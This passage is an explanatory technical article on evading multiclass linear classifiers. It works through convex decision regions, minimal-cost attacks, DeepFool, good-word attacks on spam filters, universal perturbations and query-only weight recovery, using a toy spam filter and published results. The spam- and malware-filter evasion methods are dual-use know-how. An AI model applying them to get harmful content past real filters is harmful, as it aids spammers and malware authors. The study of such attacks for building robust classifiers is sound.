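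Text classifiers have far too few classes for bounded regions. Xiao and colleagues' newsgroup filter has 20 classes and 61,188 features, so the directions that change no score gap form a space of at least 61,169 dimensions. A similar result holds for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network in which each unit outputs zero or a positive number. If no layer is wider than the input, the region of each class is either empty or unbounded, according to a proof by Grigsby and Lindsey cited in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

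An input can therefore be unlike anything in the training data and still receive a confident label. A message with "price" 200 times scores 600 for sale and 0 for the other classes. Many classifiers convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides $e^{\text{score}}$ for each class by the sum over all classes. The message $(2,1,1)$ then has a 97.6% probability of being a sale message. Pasting ten copies of it together gives $(20,10,10)$ and raises the probability to within $10^{-17}$ of 1, although the longer message contains no new information. The score has no term for distance from the training data, so a filter needs a separate rule to reject strange inputs.

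The proof only partly carries over to word counts, which can't be negative. Suppose ordinary mail always scores 0 and spam scores $p + m + v - 5$. Without feature bounds, the ordinary-mail region is an unbounded half-space, but only a bounded part of it has non-negative counts. Some class must still have an unbounded region, because finitely many bounded regions could not cover all possible counts. Upper limits on the counts make every region bounded, though the limits may be far beyond any real message. Dividing the counts by message length stops repetition from raising the score gaps.

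### Outside a region

With two classes, the boundary is a single plane and both sides are convex. With more classes, each region is convex but the rest of the space usually isn't. For example, the filter labels $(1,2,0)$ "sport" and $(1,0,4)$ "politics", each by 4 to 3 over "sale". The point halfway between them, $(1,1,2)$, scores 3 for "sale" and 2 for each of the other classes, so the filter labels it "sale" even though both original messages evade that label.

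Targeted and untargeted evasion involve regions of different shapes. An attacker who wants the sport label searches a convex set for the point that requires the least change to his original input. If any label other than "sale" will do, the set of acceptable points is a union of convex regions. The union isn't convex, but he can search its regions one at a time. The results of Nelson and colleagues for two-class classifiers remain relevant to the untargeted attack because they require only one of the two classes to be convex, and the "sale" class is convex even when all the other labels are treated as a single class.

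*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch et al., 2023) applies the convexity proof to neural networks. The last layer is usually a linear classifier, so the regions are convex in the space of features this layer receives. In the original input space, each region is a union of convex pieces and may be neither convex nor connected.

Voting among pairwise classifiers can also break convexity. In a linear classifier with one score per class, the weight differences have to agree with one another, because

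$$w_1 - w_3 = (w_1 - w_2) + (w_2 - w_3),$$

and the same holds for the constants. If sale outscores sport and sport outscores politics, sale must outscore politics. Classifiers trained separately for each pair don't have to satisfy this. Suppose that they use the following rules:

- sale beats sport if $p > m$;
- sport beats politics if $m > v$;
- sale beats politics if $p > 2v$.

Each win is worth one vote, and a three-way tie goes to sale.

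| Message $(p, m, v)$ | Sale or sport | Sport or politics | Sale or politics | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(7,0,3)$ | sale | politics | sale | sale |
| $(7,6,5)$ | sale | sport | politics | sale, by the tie rule |
| $(7,3,4)$, the midpoint | sale | politics | politics | politics |

The first two messages are in the sale region but their midpoint isn't, so the region is not convex. This example uses the tie rule, but regions can be non-convex without ties. With five classes, a class can win alone with three of four possible votes, and the match it loses can differ from one part of its region to another.

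Borgwardt points out that in some data sets a plane can separate every pair of classes, yet no power diagram separates all the classes at once. Voting can fit such data perfectly because the planes for different pairs don't have to be consistent with one another, whereas a single linear score per class can't. However, with voting, an input that lies between two inputs with the same label may get a different label.

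### Learning the partition from noisy labels

Recent results suggest that these partitions are also harder to learn than a two-class boundary. If the labels are correct, linear programming can find a classifier that fits the data in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With two classes, learning in polynomial time remains possible when some labels are flipped at random. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that this is not possible with three classes. It proves that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee close to the lowest possible error, even if it knows the noise rates. Statistical-query algorithms, which include many standard techniques, use averages over the data instead of individual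 examples.

The proof relies on a kind of label confusion that requires at least three classes. Suppose that sale and sport messages each get the correct label 60% of the time and the label "politics" otherwise, while politics messages are labelled correctly 40% of the time and as each of the other classes 30% of the time. The correct label is still the most common one for every class. But an equal mixture of sale and sport messages has 30% sale labels, 30% sport labels and 40% politics labels, the same proportions as a set of politics messages. The proof combines this with a distribution of inputs designed to hide the boundaries from statistical queries, so it gives little information about ordinary newsgroup messages.

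A linear classifier's regions must be convex, but not every division into convex regions comes from a linear classifier. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*, give an example that assigns each input to the class of its first positive feature, or to the last class if there is none. All the regions are convex, but no finite weights reproduce them exactly. With three classes, for instance, the boundaries between class 1 and the other two both lie on $x_1 = 0$, so $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_1 - w_3$ both point along the first feature. Their difference, $w_2 - w_3$, must then do so too, but the boundary between classes 2 and 3 is at $x_2 = 0$. The paper assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution. It uses the example to show that even then, and with correct labels, a standard training method called the multiclass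 perceptron can need a number of updates that grows faster than any power of the number of classes. The paper's own efficient, noise-tolerant method trains one separator per pair of classes and combines them by voting, so its regions may not be convex.

*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) keeps one weight vector per class and still obtains an efficient learning method, by assuming that the data form clusters and that the correct class always scores highest by a wide margin. The guarantee holds when an adversary replaces at most a fraction $1/(4096K^2)$ of the examples, which for $K = 3$ classes is about one in 37,000.

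## What is the cheapest change of class when the attacker knows the weights?

An attacker who knows the weights can compute exactly the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. If any wrong class will do, the attacker divides the correct class's score lead over each rival by a norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, then picks the rival with the smallest result. If the attacker wants one particular class, they must solve a small optimisation problem, because that class must outscore all the others at once.

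The example here is the three-word filter from the previous section, which scores a message $3p$ for sale, $2m$ for sport and $v$ for politics. On the message $(2,1,1)$, sale leads sport by 4 and politics by 5. Except where whole words are involved, the changes given below are just large enough to reach a tie, and the slightest further change in the same direction completes the evasion.

### The nearest boundary

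Let $k$ be the current class, $n_j = w_k - w_j$ the weight difference from rival $j$, and $g_j$ the score gap over that rival. A change $r$ alters the gap by $n_j \cdot r$, so the rival draws level when $n_j \cdot r = -g_j$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

$$|n_j \cdot r| \le \lVert n_j \rVert_* \, \lVert r \rVert.$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert$ is the size of the attacker's change $r$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the dual norm. The change must therefore have size at least $g_j / \lVert n_j \rVert_*$, and for each of the usual norms some change attains this bound.

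- Under $\ell_1$ cost, the dual norm is the largest entry of $n_j$ in absolute value. The attacker puts the whole change into that one feature.
- Under $\ell_2$ cost, the dual norm is $\ell_2$ again. The attacker moves at right angles to the boundary, by $r = -g_j\, n_j / \lVert n_j \rVert_2^2$.
- Under $\ell_\infty$ cost, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries. The attacker changes every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that helps.

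*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the distance formula for two classes and any $\ell_p$ cost with $p \ge 1$. With more classes, an untargeted attacker pays the smallest of the $K-1$ distances:

$$\min_{j \ne k} \frac{g_j}{\lVert n_j \rVert_*}.$$

The attacker doesn't need to consider third classes. If another class already scores higher than $k$ when rival $j$'s score reaches $k$'s, then a smaller change had already moved the message out of class $k$.

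In the example, the weight differences are $(3,-2,0)$ for sport and $(3,0,-1)$ for politics.

| Cost | Sale ties with sport | Sale ties with politics |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $4/3 \approx 1.33$ | $5/3 \approx 1.67$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $4/\sqrt{13} \approx 1.11$ | $5/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $4/5 = 0.80$ | $5/4 = 1.25$ |

Sport is the nearest rival in every row, although in other examples the nearest rival can depend on the norm used to measure the change. The $\ell_1$ attacker lowers "price" by $4/3$ and changes nothing else. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers "price" by $0.8$ and raises "match" by $0.8$, which gives both classes a score of 3.6.

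The one-feature result also holds when features have different costs. The dual norm of weighted $\ell_1$ cost is the largest value of $|n_{j,d}|/c_d$, which is how much of the gap feature $d$ closes per unit of cost. For two classes, Lowd and Meek explained that changing any other feature costs more than getting the same effect from the best one. For example, if removing "price" costs 5 and adding "match" costs 1, removing "price" closes only $3/5$ of a point per unit of cost and adding "match" closes 2, so the cheapest attack adds "match" twice. With $K$ classes, the attacker checks every feature against every rival, which takes about 1.16 million divisions for Xiao and colleagues' newsgroup filter.

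### Following a curved boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derived the $\ell_2$ formula for multi-class linear classifiers and turned it into an attack on neural networks. A network's scores are not linear in the input, but close to a given input they behave almost as if they were. DeepFool works as follows:

1. Compute every class's score and its gradient (the rate at which the score changes with each feature) at the current input.
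2. Treat the gradients as the weights of a linear classifier, and use the formula to find the nearest boundary.
3. Move to that boundary. If the network's output has not changed, return to step 1 from the new position.

At the end, the algorithm multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the input over the boundary. On a linear classifier, it needs only one step, because the approximation is exact.

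On GoogLeNet, a network for recognising photographs, the changes DeepFool found had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it uses the $\ell_2$ norm and the fast gradient sign method is designed to keep the $\ell_\infty$ norm small. An older attack based on general-purpose optimisation found changes almost as small as DeepFool's, but on one network it took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

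Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that the result is always the smallest possible change. The algorithm is greedy, and the boundary that looks nearest from the starting point may curve away. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why it can miss the minimum. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) identifies a case in which the linear formula is correct for a ReLU network. Such a network is exactly linear within a region around each input. If the nearest class boundary, computed from the local weights, is no farther away than the edge of that region, then the distance to the boundary is the true minimum. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on that minimum. The nearest-boundary formula remains a standard tool in this kind of analysis, for instance in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026).

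DeepFool moves an input into whichever class lies across the nearest boundary. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out that an attacker can't use it to reach a class of his choice.

### Reaching a chosen class

Suppose the attacker wants the label "politics". The smallest change that ties politics with sale is to lower "price" by $5/3$, which gives the message $(1/3, 1, 1)$. Sale and politics both score 1 there, but sport scores 2, so the filter outputs "sport". The attack fails because the attacker compared politics only with sale, the original class.

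For a target class $t$, he has to impose a condition for every rival:

$$\min_r \sum_d c_d |r_d| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_t - w_j)\cdot(x + r) + (b_t - b_j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j \ne t.$$

This becomes a linear programme if the attacker writes each $r_d$ as a non-negative increase minus a non-negative decrease and weights both by $c_d$ in the objective. The programme has $2D$ variables and $K-1$ constraints, and standard software can solve it. It has no solution if the target class's region is empty. The problem is also a linear programme under $\ell_\infty$ cost. Under $\ell_2$ cost it is a quadratic programme, which is still tractable because the target region is convex.

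In the example, politics must gain 5 points on sale and 1 point on sport:

$$-3r_p + r_v \ge 5, \qquad -2r_m + r_v \ge 1.$$

The cheapest solution under $\ell_1$ cost lowers "price" by $5/3$ and "match" by $1/2$, for a total of $13/6 \approx 2.17$. It ends at $(1/3, 1/2, 1)$, where all three classes tie with a score of 1. To check that nothing cheaper exists, multiply the first inequality by $1/3$ and the second by $1/2$, then add them:

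$$-r_p - r_m + \tfrac56 r_v \ge \tfrac{13}{6}.$$

The left side can't be greater than $|r_p| + |r_m| + |r_v|$, so this sum is at least $13/6$ for every successful change. The optimal attack removes part of a sport word from a message that the filter never classified as sport.

The simple distance formula gives only a lower bound on the cost of targeted evasion, and the gap depends on the cost function. Under $\ell_2$ cost, reaching politics costs $5\sqrt5/7 \approx 1.60$, slightly more than the 1.58 in the table. Under $\ell_\infty$ cost, the bound is exact. Lowering "price" and raising "vote" by $1.25$ each gives $(0.75, 1, 2.25)$, where sale and politics tie at 2.25 and sport scores 2.

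The $\ell_1$ attack on politics had two rivals to beat and changed two features. In general, if feature bounds don't interfere, some optimal attack changes at most $K-1$ features. To see why, suppose an optimal attack changes $K$ or more. The target's lead over each of its $K-1$ rivals depends linearly on these features, so the attacker can adjust them together without changing any of the leads. The adjustment can go in either direction, and at least one direction doesn't raise the cost. The attacker moves in that direction until one of the features returns to its original value, and repeats this until at most $K-1$ changed features remain. For the newsgroup filter, he can therefore achieve the lowest possible cost for any class that has a region by changing at most 19 of the 61,188 word counts, although some of the required counts may be negative or fractional.

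### Whole words and additions

If the spammer can only add or delete whole words, he can't remove five-thirds of a word, so he needs 2 edits to evade the classifier, assuming a tie does not count as success. He can delete "price" twice, or delete it once and add "match" once. The second option gives $(1,2,1)$, which scores 4 for sport and 3 for sale. Reaching politics takes 3 deletions, which leave only the word "vote".

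The attacker may also be unable to delete anything, because the sales pitch has to stay intact. The sale score then stays at 6 or above, and he must add "match" to reach sport or "vote" to reach politics.

| Allowed changes | Any wrong class | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Any amounts | 4/3 | 13/6 |
| Whole words | 2 | 3 |
| Any amounts, additions only | 2 | 5 |
| Whole words, additions only | 3 | 6 |

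Ruling out deletions raises the cost of reaching politics much more than the cost of reaching sport. Adding "vote", which has a weight of only 1, is a poor substitute for removing "price", which has a weight of 3. Sport remains the cheapest class to reach in every row.

In these examples, the whole-word cost is the fractional cost rounded up, but that is a coincidence of the small numbers involved. Rounding the fractional solution can also fail, since $(1/3, 1/2, 1)$ could round to $(0,1,1)$, which the filter labels "sport".

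### Feature bounds and the good word attack

Limits on individual features make the one-feature attack impossible when the best feature can't change enough to switch the class. Suppose the message must contain "price" at least once because the spammer is selling something. Lowering "price" from 2 to 1 closes 3 points of the 4-point gap between sale and sport. The spammer closes the last point by adding half a "match", which raises the total cost from $4/3$ to $3/2$.

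The same procedure works for any single boundary. The attacker ranks the features in decreasing order of weight difference per unit cost and moves each one as far as its bound allows, until the gap is closed. Any other plan would move a feature while a better one still had room to move. An untargeted attacker repeats this for each rival class and takes the cheapest result. In a targeted attack, the bounds are added as constraints to the linear programme, and the attack may change features that have reached their limits in addition to the $K-1$.

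If each feature only records whether a word is present, the same ordering gives the exact answer as long as all words cost the same to change. When the costs differ, choosing the lowest-cost set of words to change is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case.

Spammers independently worked out a rough form of this procedure, padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek measured how well such padding works in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression), on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Each filter had almost 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 point over the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to $-1$ is then enough to get half of the blocked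 spam through.

The most negative weight was $-0.133$ in the naive Bayes filter and $-0.635$ in the maximum entropy filter. Since a word only counts once, even an attacker with perfect knowledge would need at least 8 words to defeat the naive Bayes filter in this sense, and at least 2 for the other. Lowd and Meek's simulated attackers did not know the weights and needed more:

| Attacker's method | Words, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy |
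|---|---|---|
| Words commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Best words found by sending test messages | 29 | 9 |

The figures in the top row are for the most effective source of ordinary English, which was news articles for naive Bayes and online discussions for maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers had already tried them. The best lists in the bottom row took more than 60,000 test messages to find.

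Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, yet padding spam with a list of 9 words defeated it. The size of the $\ell_1$ change needed to evade a filter depends on its largest weights, and accuracy on ordinary mail gives little indication of how large those are. Lowd and Meek found that retraining on padded spam restored both filters to about their original performance, but they tested the retrained filters against the old word lists. The result therefore depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers can find new words.

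Malware in PDF files is a similar case. Demontis and colleagues represented each file by how often it contained each of 114 keywords, and capped each count at the highest value seen in training. An attacker can easily insert keywords, but removing one may break the file, so the best strategy is to insert the most useful keyword as many times as possible. Demontis and colleagues expected a general measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its weights to predict its security. But on the PDF data, one classifier was harder to evade than a standard support vector machine even though its weights were less even. They attribute this to the measure including all the weights, when this attacker can only exploit those that help evasion when a count goes up.

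### Many tiny changes in high dimension

Pictures allow a different kind of attack, in which every feature changes slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used linear classifiers to explain why such changes can be effective. Suppose an attacker may change each of $D$ pixels by at most $\varepsilon$. If he changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that helps him, and the average absolute weight is $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m D$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $m$, this shift grows in proportion to $D$.

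The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences over all features. If the gap is 5 and every weight difference is $0.1$ in absolute value, the attacker must change each pixel by $0.5$ in a 100-pixel image, but only by $0.005$ in a 10,000-pixel image. Random noise is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel out. In the larger image, noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by $\varepsilon$ typically shifts the gap by about $10\varepsilon$, compared with $1{,}000\varepsilon$ for the attack.

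Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A logistic regression classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attack changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier for all ten digits reached an error rate of 99.9%. The change is not tiny, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people could still read the digits. The attack on networks is called the "fast gradient sign method" because it uses the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weights.

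The argument assumes that the score gap stays roughly constant as the number of features increases, which need not be true. For example, suppose we replace each pixel with four identical copies, keep the old weight on every copy and multiply the constants by four. The sum of the weights and the score gap both become four times as large, so the attacker has to change each pixel by as much as before. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) similarly argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. It illustrates this with images described by only two numbers, which many different lines separate perfectly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) also offers an alternative to the dimensional explanation.

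Later accounts state the conditions more carefully. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires $|w \cdot x|$ to be much smaller than $\lVert w \rVert$ for small changes to succeed. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that any accurate linear classifier is easy to evade if the averages of two classes are close together, but that a robust one probably exists if they are far apart. Consistent with this, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) mentions experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples. Many tiny changes can therefore add up in high dimension, but they may not be enough to change the class.

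The argument mostly fails for word counts. A spammer can't add $0.005$ of each word in a vocabulary of 10,000, because the smallest possible step is one word, and adding one of each would lengthen the message by 10,000 words. Most counts are zero, so they can't go down. The spammer's total change in word counts is an $\ell_1$ distance, and the smallest change that closes the gap is the gap divided by the largest entry of the weight difference instead of the sum of the entries. With a gap of 5 and entries of $0.1$, the spammer needs 50 words whether the vocabulary has 100 words or 10,000. A larger vocabulary only helps if it contains a word with a larger weight difference.

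Sparsity can weaken the attack on images too. A few large coefficients in a suitable representation are often enough to describe natural data. The defence in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) keeps those coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which discards most of the attacker's tiny changes before they can add up. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that, for a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights, this very probably reduces the attack's effect to about $s/N$ of its original size, where $s$ of the $N$ coefficients are kept. If 40 of 784 coefficients are enough to describe a digit, about 5% of the effect remains.

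### One change for many inputs

An attacker may prefer to prepare a single change and apply it to everything he sends. A spammer's list of good words is an example, since the same words help every message. Su and colleagues compare three versions of the problem for linear support vector machines, all with $\ell_2$ cost:

- a single-input change, computed for one image;
- a class-wide change, the same for all images of one class;
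- a universal change, the same for every image.

The best change for a single input is the move to the nearest boundary given above. With two classes, the best class-wide change is straight towards the only boundary, which is the same direction for every input in the class. With more classes, different inputs may have different nearest boundaries. Su and colleagues choose the boundary that is nearest for the largest number of inputs and move the whole class towards it. This rule is sensible but not always best. If 60% of the inputs are 2 units from one boundary and the other 40% are half a unit from another, an attacker who can move inputs by at most 1 unit should move them towards the second boundary.

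With two classes, a universal change can flip the labels of inputs in only one of them. Adding $r$ changes every input's score by the same amount, $w \cdot r$. If this amount is negative, it can turn positive scores negative, but it moves negative scores further from the boundary. The fooling rate, meaning the share of inputs whose label changes, therefore can't exceed the share of the larger class.

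Similar reasoning applies to $K$ classes. A universal change $r$ shifts the score of class $k$ by $w_k \cdot r$ on every input. Inputs already assigned to the class whose score gains the most stay there, so the change can fool the classifier on inputs from at most $K-1$ classes. To fool it on as many inputs as possible, the attacker should spare the class with the fewest. Su and colleagues do this by moving every input along that class's own weight vector. They state that this direction always favours the class, but this is not quite right. If the class has weights $(1,0)$ and a rival has $(3,1)$, a step along $(1,0)$ raises the rival's score three times as much.

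They tested the formulas on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 features each. The sizes in the table are $\ell_2$ norms.

| Data | Average size of an image | Average single-input change | Universal change | Fooling rate of universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 and 1 | 8.79 | 1.74 | 3 | 53.66% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 9.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, dog and truck | 30.45 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 52.93% |
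| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 29.97 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 89.60% |

Class-wide changes were of similar size. A change of size 2 got 0s classified as 1s, one of size 1 got 6s classified as 8s, and one of size 0.5 got horses classified as deer. Computing a single-input change took 0.5 to 30 milliseconds on a laptop.

The universal fooling rates are close to their theoretical limits. In the two-digit test, the rate of 53.66% corresponds to 1,135 of the 2,115 test images, which is the number of 1s in the test set. With ten classes, the limit is at least 90%, because the smallest class can't hold more than a tenth of the images. This higher limit accounts for much of the difference between the two-class and ten-class rates. On MNIST, the ten-class attack made the classifier label the fooled images "5", the class it predicted least often.

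Su and colleagues conclude that classifiers with more classes are easier to fool because their boundaries are closer. This must be true if one adds classes to a fixed classifier, since the attacker can then choose the smallest change from a longer list. The experiments are weaker evidence, because 0 and 1 are unusually easy digits to tell apart and a different program trained the ten-class classifiers. Su and colleagues also suggest that the changes to CIFAR-10 images are harder to see because these images have more features. That agrees with the argument about high dimension, but dogs and trucks are also much harder for a linear classifier to separate than 0s and 1s, and smaller score gaps alone would make the changes smaller.

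## What can an attacker learn from labels alone?

An attacker who sees only labels can still evade a linear classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input. With two classes, the attacker can recover the weights to any accuracy, up to a common scale, and the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. With more classes, getting an input assigned to any wrong class is about as easy, but getting it assigned to a chosen class is harder, and the general method for doing so needs far too many queries to be practical for text.

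### Recovering the weights of a two-class filter

Suppose that a filter blocks a message if $3p - 2m - v > 0$, where $p$, $m$ and $v$ are the counts of "price", "match" and "vote". The attacker doesn't know this formula, but he has one blocked message, $(2,1,1)$, and one accepted message, $(0,1,2)$. If the features can take any value, he can use a method that Lowd and Meek designed for this situation:

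1. Find a feature that matters. The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted message, with a query after each change. The label has to flip somewhere along the way. Here it flips at once, when "price" falls from 2 to 0, so "price" has a positive weight. This step takes at most $D$ queries.
2. Find the boundary. A binary search on "price" between 0 and 2 closes in on 1, where the score is zero.
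3. Step away from the boundary. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, so the attacker can call the weight of "price" 1. Raising "price" by 1 from the boundary gives $(2,1,1)$, which has a score of 1 in these units.
4. Measure the other features. The attacker changes "match" by larger and larger amounts, in both directions, until the label flips, and then finds the exact point by binary search. The label flips when he has added 1.5, so the weight of "match" is $-1/1.5 = -2/3$. For "vote" it flips at 3, which gives $-1/3$.

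The recovered weights, $(1, -2/3, -1/3)$, are the true ones divided by 3. (Lowd and Meek take the step in the opposite direction. That works equally well, but in this example it would require negative word counts.)

Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the label, so the attacker uses the costs to decide when to stop searching. Let $f$ be the feature from the first step, with weight 1 and cost $c_f$ per unit. Changing feature $i$ shifts the score more per unit of cost than changing $f$ only if $|w_i|/c_i > 1/c_f$, so the attacker can treat any weight with magnitude below $c_i/c_f$ as zero.

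He then picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost and runs a final line search along that feature, starting from his own message. If the weights and this search are each accurate to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon/4$, the cost of the disguise is at most $(1+\varepsilon/4)^2$ times the minimum, which is less than $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum for any $\varepsilon$ below 8.

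### When words are only present or absent

Line searches are impossible if each feature only records whether a word occurs. Lowd and Meek prove that in this case deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses a filter with a whole-number threshold $t$ and whole-number weights for every word except one, whose weight is between 0 and 1. That word can change the label only if the weights of the other words in the message sum to exactly $t$. Deciding whether such a set of words exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

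The attacker can manage without this information. If adding or removing any word counts as one change, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from an accepted message, which it treats as a heavily altered version of the spam. It then undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one new one, as long as the filter still accepts the message. It stops when neither step is possible.

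To see where the factor of 2 comes from, let $G$ be the amount by which the spam's score must fall, and suppose that the best disguise makes $m$ changes. At least one of these lowers the score by $G/m$ or more. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped at a disguise with more than $2m$ changes. Undoing any one of them would get the message blocked, so the others, of which there are at least $2m$, lower the score by less than $G$ in total. If we group $2m$ of them into $m$ pairs, some pair must lower the score by less than $G/m$. The algorithm could have replaced that pair with the good change from the best disguise, so it would not have stopped. (If the two disguises have changes in common, the proof compares only the changes that differ.)

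Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on the Hotmail messages described earlier. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could add or remove only words that were on a fixed list. They ran the test 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
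|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

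No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, so the guaranteed factor of 2 was pessimistic. But the table leaves out 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the label. A short word list looks like the better choice for a spammer, because against the maximum entropy filter it cut queries by more than 90% and made the typical disguise only two words longer.

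### Searching without the weights

An attacker who wants just one small change that evades the classifier doesn't need to know the weights. Nelson and colleagues search for such a change directly, and their method works for any classifier whose source region, the one the attacker wants to leave, is convex.

Under weighted $\ell_1$ cost, the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped ball around the original input $x$. The ball has $2D$ corners, and at each corner the attacker has spent the whole budget on raising or lowering a single feature:

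$$x \pm \frac{C}{c_d}\, e_d,$$

where $e_d$ has a 1 in position $d$ and zeros elsewhere. The key lemma is that if any input of cost $C$ lies outside a convex source region, at least one of these corners does too.

For the proof, take an input $x + r$ of cost $C = \sum_d c_d |r_d|$. For each feature that changed, let $v_d$ be the corner that moves feature $d$ in the same direction as $r_d$, and let $\alpha_d = c_d |r_d| / C$. These fractions are positive and sum to 1, and

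$$\sum_d \alpha_d v_d = x + \sum_d \frac{c_d |r_d|}{C} \cdot \frac{C}{c_d}\, \mathrm{sign}(r_d)\, e_d = x + r.$$

The altered input $x + r$ is therefore a weighted average of corners. If all the corners were in the source region, $x + r$ would be too, because the region is convex.

For example, the three-class filter from the previous two sections has scores of $3p$ for sale, $2m$ for sport and $v$ for politics. The message is again $(2,1,1)$ and every change costs 1 per unit. At $C = 1$, the six corners are $(1,1,1)$, $(3,1,1)$, $(2,0,1)$, $(2,2,1)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,2)$, and the filter labels all of them "sale". Six queries are therefore enough to show that no change of cost 1 or less can evade the filter. At $C = 1.5$, lowering "price" gives $(0.5,1,1)$, which the filter labels "sport". The minimum evasion cost is therefore between 1 and 1.5, and its true value is $4/3$.

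The multi-line search repeats this test. It keeps a lower bound $C^+$ and an upper bound $C^-$ on the minimal cost, and queries the corners at $\sqrt{C^+ C^-}$. If every corner is inside the region, this cost becomes the new lower bound. Otherwise it becomes the new upper bound, and the search drops every direction whose corner was still inside, because by convexity that direction can't leave the region at a lower cost. The number of rounds is

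$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

If the bounds start a factor of 1,000 apart and the attacker accepts $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $L = 7$. The search needs at most $2DL$ queries, or about 857,000 for Xiao and colleagues' newsgroup filter.

Nelson and colleagues reduce this to the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ by following one direction for $K$ steps of binary search before checking the others. (Here $K$ counts steps, not classes.) If all the other directions are still inside at the new lower bound, the attacker has advanced $K$ steps while needing only one full check. If one of them is outside, he can drop at least the direction he has just followed. Full checks take about $2D \cdot L/K$ queries in total and rounds that drop directions take about $2D \cdot K$, so $K \approx \sqrt{L}$ minimizes the total. The saving is smaller than the order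 suggests, because $L$ grows so slowly. The exact bound is $L + (2\lceil\sqrt{L}\rceil + 1) \cdot 2D$, which for $L = 7$ is no better than $2DL$.

An attacker with no accepted message can find one by querying the corners at 2, 4, 16 and 256 times a known lower bound, and so on, squaring the multiple each time. For two-class linear classifiers, Nelson and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who has an accepted message move each feature only towards its value there, which halves the number of directions. But this shortcut can miss the minimum. In the two-class example, $(3,6,1)$ is an accepted message with more "price" than the spam. An attacker using the shortcut would therefore never try lowering "price", which costs 1, and would settle for adding 1.5 "match".

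The lemma also assumes that every corner is a permitted input. If the message must contain "price" at least once, the lowest-cost change that leaves the sale region alters two features and has a cost of 1.5, as the previous section showed. The lowest-cost way to leave by changing only one feature is to add "match" twice, which has a cost of 2.

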